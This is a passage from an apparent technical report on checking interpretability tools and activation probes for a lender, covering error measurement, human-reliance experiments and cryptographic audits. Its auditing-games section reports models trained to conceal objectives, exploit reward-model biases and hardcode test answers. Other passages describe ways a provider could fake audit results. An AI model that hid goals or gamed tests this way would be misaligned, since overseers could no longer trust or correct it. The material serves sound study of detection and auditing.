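Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless text dilutes the attack. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 0.9 each and every other token scores 0.05. The average is 0.475 in a 20-token prompt but 0.051 in a 10,000-token prompt, barely above the 0.05 for harmless text.

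Using the highest score avoids dilution but gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. Averaging over ten tokens at a time was a good compromise, since one odd token could no longer trigger the probe alone. Gao calculates that a detector with an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each message will flag about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A deployer therefore needs to know whether a false-positive rate is per message, per conversation or per document.

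The weighted-average probe also worked well after training on long prompts, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but this training took 22 times as much compute. No probe was best on every kind of input. The probe in the last row of the table still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns.

Kramár and colleagues tested only one kind of misuse, and only the text users send, not the model's answers. A later study by Alfano, Stein and colleagues, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), covers both sides of the conversation. They trained a probe on over a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Another language model had produced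 the labels, so these figures also depend on the accuracy of its labelling.

The probe's false-positive rate varied widely with the traffic. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, it flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A security company and an ordinary software company could use the same probe at the same threshold and have false-positive rates that differ more than twentyfold. Probes can also fail on inputs designed to mislead them.

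### Labelling a sample

A lender that receives only scores can still measure the probe's errors on its own summaries. It needs the score for every summary, not just the flagged ones, and staff who label a random sample without seeing the scores. Rakuten's difficulty in moving from synthetic to real messages suggests that synthetic summaries are a poor substitute for real ones.

It is tempting to label only the flagged summaries, but this reveals nothing about recall. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.8, the probe flags 900 of 30,000 summaries. Staff check 300 of the flagged ones and find that 200 are faulty, which suggests about 600 faulty summaries among the 900. They also check 1,000 of the 29,100 unflagged summaries and find five faulty ones, which suggests that the probe missed about 146. The estimated recall is

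600 / (600 + 146) = 80%

and the estimated false-positive rate is about 1%. The lender's claim was that the probe catches at least 90% of faulty summaries and flags at most 2% of sound ones, so the recall looks too low.

Five misses are too few to estimate the recall precisely. The 95% interval for 5 in 1,000 runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or from 62 to 339 missed summaries, so the recall could be from 64% to 91%. The lender could narrow this range by checking more of the unflagged summaries that scored just below the threshold, where most of the misses probably are. It would then have to estimate the misses in each score range separately and add them up, because otherwise the extra checks would distort the total.

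### Choosing the threshold

A provider's threshold reflects which errors the provider most wants to avoid. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and Google does not want to obstruct normal users. The lender may be more concerned about misses, since an unsupported figure that the probe fails to flag could lead it to refuse a sound applicant.

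The table shows an invented example with 10,000 summaries, of which 250 are faulty. A false alarm costs $10 in employee time. The last two columns give the total cost of errors if a missed faulty summary costs $200 or $50.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Cost at $200 per miss | Cost at $50 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75 | 39 | $15,390 | $4,140 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 98 | $10,980 | $3,480 |
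| 0.6 | 20 | 390 | $7,900 | $4,900 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1,560 | $17,600 | $16,100 |

The best threshold is 0.6 if a miss costs $200 and 0.8 if it costs $50. The lender needs only a rough idea of how many needless reviews it would accept to prevent one miss, not exact costs. It should choose the threshold on one set of labelled summaries and measure the errors on another, because a threshold chosen to suit one set will look better on that set than it is.

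The number of sound summaries also limits how strict a threshold the lender can justify. Gao shows that 95% confidence in a false-positive rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance that all 59 would score below the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. By the same calculation, a limit of 1% requires 299 cases. Two of Gao's own thresholds, set for a 10% false-positive rate, produced rates of 19% and 20% on the test cases, which apparently differed from the cases he had used to set them.

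### Comparing with a text classifier

The lender should also test a classifier that reads only the text, because it could run one without the provider's help. The classifier could be a small fine-tuned model, or a language model given the file and the summary and told to look for unsupported figures. To compare the classifier fairly with the probe, the lender sets both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on the same labelled summaries, then compares recall.

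Deployers cannot tell from published comparisons which monitoring method will work best on their own traffic. In the Gemini study, prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the text gave a weighted error of 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the researchers' chosen probe, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Alfano and colleagues' probe did better than text classifiers on long agent sessions but worse on isolated requests at low false-positive rates. Gao found that adding a probe to a simple word-based classifier raised recall from 38% to 64% on one data set, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 5%, but adding the probe did not help in his test with hidden instructions.

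If the probe and the text classifier are equally accurate, the lender should usually choose the classifier, because the lender can keep the same version for as long as it likes and an auditor can rerun it. The probe's main practical advantage is its low running cost, which matters more for a million emails than for 10,000 summaries.

The lender can also combine the probe with a language model. Kramár and colleagues relied on a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large.

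### Repeating the test

The measured error rates apply to the traffic the lender sampled. They may change if the lender starts lending to small businesses, accepts files in another language or receives much longer documents. Before any such change, the lender can label some of the new files and test the probe on them separately, since the combined error rate could be low even if the probe does badly on the new files.

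The lender can watch for unplanned changes by comparing the distribution of this month's scores with that of the sample it labelled. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested automatic monitoring of this kind on four safety classifiers. The monitoring detected 87% of the shifts, with false-alarm rates between 2% and 10%. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the lender would still have to label new summaries to find out whether the probe had become less accurate.

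Scores can also look normal while errors increase, for example if summaries with a new kind of unsupported figure score as low as sound ones. The lender would have some chance of noticing this if it checked a small random sample of unflagged summaries each month. The lender also has to retest the probe whenever the provider changes the model, since Shire and Kim found an update that raised the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC barely changed.

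## Checking that people decide better with the explanation

An explanation can be true of the model and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the lender's open model suggests "decline" on a loan file, and tests have confirmed that two missed payments caused the suggestion. The underwriter sees this explanation beside it. If the suggestion is right, the explanation may help her accept it sooner. If it is wrong, perhaps because the bank recorded the missed payments by mistake, the explanation helps only if it leads her to check the record.

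### Appropriate reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's right outputs and correcting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

The table shows an invented example with 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right.

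| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All suggestions accepted | 76 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, the underwriters still make 20 mistakes. They reject six fewer right suggestions but accept six more wrong ones, so over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%. They also follow the model more often and would probably say they trust it more, so a vendor that measured only trust or acceptance would wrongly report that the explanations helped.

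*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) experimentally tested interfaces that explained an AI system's advice. The interfaces improved people's understanding and trust, but also made them over-rely on the system more. The paper concludes that the increased understanding and trust partly explain the increased over-reliance.

### Experiments with highlighted words and visible formulas

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in each one the AI alone would have done better than people and the AI together. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy,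 even an explanation with no useful content.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with words highlighted in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

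On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On two of them, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This did not happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

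The researchers also tried showing the argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. They may have learned to distrust the advice without being able to find the right answer themselves.

Deployers can use this comparison as a standard. An insurer, for example, can already get a rough measure of confidence from some hosted models by requesting log-probabilities, so it should pay for an explanation only if the explanation improves on that measure.

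Bansal and colleagues produced some of their highlights with LIME, which can be unfaithful to the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by showing some participants the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Everyone received the same predictions, and the researchers varied only whether people could see the formula's weights and whether it used two facts about each apartment or eight.

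People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version, even though following them would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate.

The formula also made mistakes. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the weights on their screens showed its cause.

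Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this happened because the extra detail distracted people from the apartment. In later experiments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the weights also corrected mistakes better when they had to estimate every price before being shown the model. A lender could easily apply both findings by marking unusual loan files and asking underwriters for their own view before showing them the model's suggestion.

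### Clinicians and a biased model

Crowd workers may behave differently from professionals. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, including three with a model that was deliberately given a systematic bias. About half also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

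Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat but probably did not undo most of the harm.

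The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the advice. This is the most worrying result for a deployer, because trained professionals could be fooled even when the explanations showed them what was wrong.

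A smaller experiment with specialists also found little benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. One of these compared three kinds of explanation by how well 118 people without medical expertise understood, trusted and liked them. A vendor could truthfully say that its explanations did best in such a comparison without having shown that they improve diagnosis.

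### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Studies measure performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

If underwriters' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points, ignoring a small correction for sample size.

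People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither adding explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this contrast. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, the lender can't expect an explanation to make up for an underwriter's inability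 to judge the file.

The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), has since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI. By late October the agents had included 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation.

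That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and warn that it does not establish a cause, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also report the link only for gains over people working alone. Such gains can come from people agreeing more often with a more accurate AI. Crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so earlier experiments with crowd workers may understate what an underwriter could gain.

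### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments failed because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking 731 people to choose the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

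In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance. In large mazes it reduced over-reliance, because solving the maze alone took a lot of effort and following a coloured line to see whether it crossed a wall took much less. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In a simplified form, the theory is that a person checks an output when

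chance that it is wrong × cost of missing the error > cost of checking

Suppose an underwriter thinks that 5% of suggestions are wrong and would spend an hour to avoid one bad decision. A check is then worth three minutes of her time on average. She will skip a check that takes 20 minutes of reading the file, but will do one that takes two minutes. An explanation that gives the page and line of the bank statement could cut the check from 20 minutes to two. If the explanation shows only that a feature labelled "missed payments" was active, she still has to search the file.

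The most useful explanation for her may therefore be about the loan file rather than the model. Linking each sentence of a summary to its source document requires no access to activations. Findings from inside the model could serve the same purpose if they showed her where to look. For example, a probe for unsupported figures could mark the sentence with the highest score.

The maze experiments are a favourable case because a visible wall made every wrong answer easy to spot, whereas a wrong suggestion on a loan file may come with a sensible explanation. The clinicians' results are also hard to fit to the theory, since it takes little effort to see that a model is relying on the wrong part of an X-ray. Perhaps the clinicians did not know what a sound model would have highlighted, or did not think to check the image.

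### SAE features and written descriptions

None of these experiments gave people findings from inside a language model. No published trial appears to have measured whether a deployer's staff make better decisions when they use SAE features, probe scores or NLA descriptions.

The closest study is *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* by Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), two of whom work at Capital One, a US bank. The three built a tool that shows which SAE features are associated with a text classifier's predictions and errors, and gave it to five PhD students who research interpretability or explainability. Each student spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic.

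The students liked the tool, but some features had no clear meaning. Others did not respond as expected when the students typed test phrases, partly because a feature's activity can depend on words outside the short extract on the screen. The study assessed how usable the tool was, so it does not show whether the students understood the classifier better. A compliance officer without the students' training would probably find the features harder to interpret.

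Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with AI agents instead of people in *Would this change your answer?*. They asked whether findings from inside a model help an observer predict what would change its behaviour. In one example, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

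For each such case, an agent saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). None of these tools improved the agents' predictions on either of the two main models studied. The result was the same with agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

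The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. NLA descriptions stated a cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The agents had to guess the cause from hints, which misled them about as much as they helped.

An underwriter might use the readings differently, but she would have less time to study them. She could also answer this kind of question better by making the edit and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues barred their agents from doing this because it would have given the agents the answer.

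### Auditing games

Tools that read activations have worked better for investigators looking for a hidden fault. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have an objective and conceal it, and other teams then try to find out what the objective is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human teams in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit known biases in the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed. The teams could also use behavioural tests, so the game does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

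Later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from that earlier work. One hidden motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The agents had to name the motivation without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

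This is a large relative improvement, but the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. An audit that catches 15% of hidden objectives and raises no false alarms would give the lender little assurance. If the lender puts the chance of a hidden objective at 5%, a clean result lowers it only to about 4.3%. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

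Sheshadri and colleagues ran the game on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations, by having a second model write many openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. On models trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone.

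Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents can fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. An SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

In another case the agent did use the clue. On one version of a model biased against AI regulation, it found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. Features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until the bias appeared.

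It is uncertain how far these results apply to faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberate training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the hidden behaviour easier to find. That could be why the same kinds of tool helped in auditing games but did not help Karvonen and colleagues' agents with natural behaviours.

### Why the auditors' gain does not reach a compliance officer

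An auditor can treat an NLA description as a lead to check. Suppose one description in ten points to a real problem, and she can check each one in ten minutes by questioning the model. She will find a real problem after 100 minutes on average, and the false leads will have wasted only her time. But a compliance officer who acts on one such description from a report, without checking it, has a 90% chance of being wrong.

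The two also have different questions to answer. The auditor wants to know whether the model has a general fault, such as a bias against some group of customers. The compliance officer may have to decide whether the model labelled yesterday's email correctly. She would learn little about that email from even a successful audit, and she could usually answer the question by reading the email.

A deployer could benefit from the auditor's work if she received a conclusion the auditor had already tested, along with a description of the tests. If she received only a raw list of features, she would have to do the auditor's job without the auditor's access.

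### A trial for the lender

The lender can test whether an explanation helps its underwriters. Suppose it is considering showing them the passages of the file that most influenced the model's suggestion to approve or decline, beside the suggestion itself. It could run the test on 60 closed loan files for which senior staff have agreed on the right decision. The model's suggestion was right on 40 and wrong on 20. The wrong suggestions should be mistakes the model really made, so that the explanations are the ones it would produce in daily use.

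The lender divides 24 underwriters into two groups. The 60 files form two sets of 30, each with 20 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones, and the software shows all 60 in random order.

| | First set of files | Second set of files |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Suggestion and confidence | Suggestion, confidence and explanation |
| Group B | Suggestion, confidence and explanation | Suggestion and confidence |

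Every underwriter judges every file once, and for each file, half the underwriters see the explanation, so a set of unusually hard files can't make the explanations look worse than they are. Nobody should tell the underwriters how many suggestions are wrong. With more staff, the lender could add a group that gets links to the source documents instead of the explanation.

The main result should be the decisions people make, but the lender can also record other measures. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment on answers from a language model, recorded how accurate and confident people were, how long they took and whether they clicked on sources. Ratings alone can mislead. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people said they were more confident in the simple visible formula but did not follow it more closely.

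Suppose the trial produces these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 85% | 92% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 60% | 45% |

A third of the suggestions in the trial were wrong, which is far more than in daily work. If e is the share of wrong suggestions in daily work, the accuracy to expect there is

(1 − e) × share of right suggestions accepted + e × share of wrong suggestions rejected

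With e at 5%, the explanations raise accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but the lender should also count each kind of error. In 10,000 files, the underwriters would wrongly reject 665 fewer suggestions and wrongly accept 75 more. If wrongly accepting a suggestion does more than about nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the explanations do more harm than good.

The trial would detect only large effects. It yields 240 judgements of wrong suggestions with explanations and 240 without. If all these judgements were independent, the 15-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 24 points. The real interval is wider, because one underwriter's judgements tend to resemble each other. Even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could not tell whether explanations of the biased model helped a little or not at all. The underwriters may also be more careful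 in a trial than in their daily work, where over-reliance could be higher than the trial suggests.

If the explanations mainly make underwriters agree with the model, the lender can show them to the engineers who test the model instead of to the underwriters. The lender must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, whether or not those reasons help an underwriter decide.

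## Having a finding checked without handing over the weights

A lender can count a probe's errors on its own loan summaries, but it cannot see how the provider produced the scores. The provider might have retrained the probe since the test, or read the activations of a different model. The lender has even less evidence for checking an explanation, because it cannot suppress a feature in the hosted model and see the effect.

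Before relying on such a finding, the lender needs evidence that someone ran the analysis as described on the model that answers the lender's requests, and that an outsider who repeated it would get the same result. Publishing the weights would make most of this easy to check, but providers of closed models won't publish them. They can instead give an auditor access to the model, or use hardware or mathematical methods to prove facts about the model without revealing its weights.

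### An auditor with access under contract

In the simplest arrangement, an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the provider's systems. The auditor can read the code, rerun the probe and question the engineers. The lender then reads the auditor's conclusions.

This kind of access grew in 2026. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had decided to open its safety practices to outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures.

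METR's study of the pace of development at Anthropic gives an idea of the effort involved. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

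There is precedent for giving auditors deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell point out that under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors of very large online platforms get the source code and all relevant data. Reviews of AI models still mostly concern behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu find that the UK's AI Security Institute has some access to internals for a subset of models, but that its reports do not typically include probe results that others could reproduce.

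The reliability of an auditor's report depends on the auditor's competence and independence. The report describes the model only as it was during the visit, and the provider could update it a week later. The auditor should also send some requests through the customers' interface, because the copy on an engineer's machine may not be the one customers use.

### Remote access deeper than outputs

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format but not currently feasible. Remote access would work like NDIF's service for open models, where the auditor runs experiments on the provider's servers. The auditor could fit an independent probe for unsupported figures, or remove a direction from the activations and see whether the output changes.

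The provider's main worry is that the auditor, or someone who breaks into the auditor's account, will steal activations. To protect the model, the provider could let the auditor export only totals, such as the number of faulty summaries the probe caught. The auditor could not then examine the individual cases the probe got wrong, unless the provider allowed this on its own servers.

Remote access does not prove which model the auditor is examining. A dishonest provider could return activations from a different model that gives more reassuring results. The auditor can make this harder by sending the same few hundred texts through both the remote connection and the customers' interface and comparing the token probabilities. These should agree closely if the model and settings are the same.

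### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed region of a processor that runs a computation on secret data and signs a statement of what it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the region's memory, so that even the computer's operating system cannot read it, and records a hash of the software it loaded.

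A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight in a model produces a completely different hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. To check a TEE remotely, the auditor sends it a random number. The processor then signs a report containing that number and the software's hash, using a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

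Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this foundation:

1. The TEE starts from public software and proves this with a signed report.
2. The provider sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and data. Neither can read what the other sent.
3. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and data to one overall result. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.
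4. When a customer later sends a prompt, another TEE confirms that the model it has loaded has the audited hash. It then signs each reply together with the prompt, the hash and the audit result.

The last step would tell a lender that the audited model wrote its summary, which an auditor's visit cannot do.

The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, but the test code could also be a probe. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor (GPU) without a TEE. At those speeds, processing 1,000 loan files of 3,000 tokens each would take 19 days instead of about four hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support TEEs to reduce the overhead to about five times normal use.

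To fit the model into the TEE, the researchers stored each weight in four bits instead of 16. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, and compression caused part of that drop. Compression also alters the activations, so a provider that audits a probe on a compressed copy should repeat the audit on the full model.

The arrangement depends on the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack TEEs. The provider could run the audit on hardware from several makers, so that producing a false result would require breaking every TEE. But a single broken TEE could then leak the weights.

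Even perfect hardware does not guarantee a good analysis. *KNOX* (2026), a system for checking AI agents' actions against regulations, uses signed records that show which judge decided, what it was shown and what it answered. Whether the judge was right has to be tested separately. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar signature for each reply, which proves that a known guardrail ran without revealing the agent behind it. A lender could use such signatures to confirm that the provider ran the agreed probe on every summary, but it would still have to measure how often the probe errs.

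### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor relies on mathematics instead of trusting a hardware maker. The provider proves that a calculation on the secret weights gave a stated result, without revealing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists three requirements: an honest provider can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts (completeness), a dishonest one cannot in practice (soundness), and the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond the result (zero knowledge). Beforehand, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, so that the provider cannot swap them later.

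This is already practical for a small calculation such as a probe's. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, built a detector for answers that the source documents do not support, which is close to what the lender wants. The detector combines activations from the answer into one vector v, converts the documents into a vector d, and measures the distance between them:

D = √((v − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − d))

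Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the vectors usually vary little. Suppose v − d = (2, 1) and the weights for the two directions are 0.25 and 4. Then D² = 0.25 × 2² + 4 × 1² = 5, so D is about 2.24. With a threshold of 2, the detector flags the answer, mostly because of the smaller difference.

On medical questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama 3 8B, almost as good as GPT-4o acting as a judge (0.948). The detector took 0.77 milliseconds per answer, and the proof took another 11.2. It did worse on partially supported answers, with an AUROC as low as 0.82 on questions that require several documents. A loan summary with one wrong figure probably resembles a partially supported answer more than an outright contradiction.

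The proof covers only the formula and the threshold. Yu and colleagues left out the language model because proving its whole computation would be too slow. A valid proof therefore shows that the provider applied the agreed rule to some vector v, but not that v came from running the model on the lender's file. A dishonest provider could substitute the activations from a harmless answer.

Closing that gap means proving the model's own run. Several groups are working on this, with different compromises:

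- *Sable* (2026) proves the exact computation, but only for open models, because the proofs would gradually reveal a closed model's weights. A proof takes up 106 to 477 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. The customer must also receive the full input, including any hidden instructions the provider added.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reaches models with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the layers. It makes no zero-knowledge claim either.
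- *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) hides the weights and keeps the proofs the same size however large the model is. Its demonstration is a version of DeepSeek, but producing the proofs still takes a lot of computation.
- *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out a design for commercial interfaces that would hide the weights in every proof.

Checking a random sample of layers takes less work than checking them all, but it can miss a falsified one. If a provider falsifies one of 80 layers on each request and the auditor checks eight at random, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it on one request and a 96% chance of catching it at least once over 30 requests (1 − 0.9³⁰). Sampling is therefore likely to expose a provider that cheats regularly, but it gives little assurance about the summary of a single loan file.

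All of these proofs also depend on the commitment being to the right weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes this. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving fair-lending statistics to bank examiners, acknowledges that its current version lacks a separate commitment, so a proof shows only that "some circuit compiled from some weights" produced the figure. An examiner could trust the arithmetic but could not independently confirm that the figure came from the model the bank says it uses.

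### A certificate with a hash of the weights

A provider can also publish its results as a certificate that software can recheck. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proposed one for a transformer's blocks, each made up of an attention step and an MLP. The method builds a substitute for a block, runs both on a set of prompts, and records how closely their outputs match. The certificate lists the model, the prompts, the thresholds, the measured errors and the hashes of all the files. A checking tool confirms the hashes and recomputes the errors.

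In Andric's experiments, the substitute was a copy of the block's own weights in another format. The certificates therefore show that two programs run the same weights in nearly the same way. Andric acknowledges that they don't show what the weights do. For one block of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the copy matched the original within the chosen tolerance on only 94.5% of tokens, even though the weights were identical. Anyone who reproduces a probe score on different software should also expect small differences, so the parties need to agree in advance how large they may be.

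The certificates cover only the prompts tested, which for TinyLlama were four short sentences and then ten more. Andric also proved a theorem about how errors add up across blocks. If two blocks have errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂, and the second can magnify a difference by at most L₂, then the final error is at most

ε₁ × L₂ + ε₂

With both errors at 0.01 and L₂ at 3, the limit is 0.04. But the limits on L for the blocks he examined range from about 160,000 to 600,000, so an error of 0.002 could in theory grow to more than 300 in a single block, though the largest error he measured was about 2.

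A certificate can also record weak evidence accurately. In another experiment, weakening one MLP led TinyLlama to refuse three of 12 harmful requests instead of none, as judged by a keyword search. Someone with the files could confirm every number and still know little about the model's safety.

The format would suit a probe better. A provider could list the hashes of the model, the probe and the test set, along with the threshold and the error counts. For a closed model, the lender could not run the check itself because the check requires the weights, but an auditor or a trusted execution environment (TEE) could.

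### Detecting a substituted model

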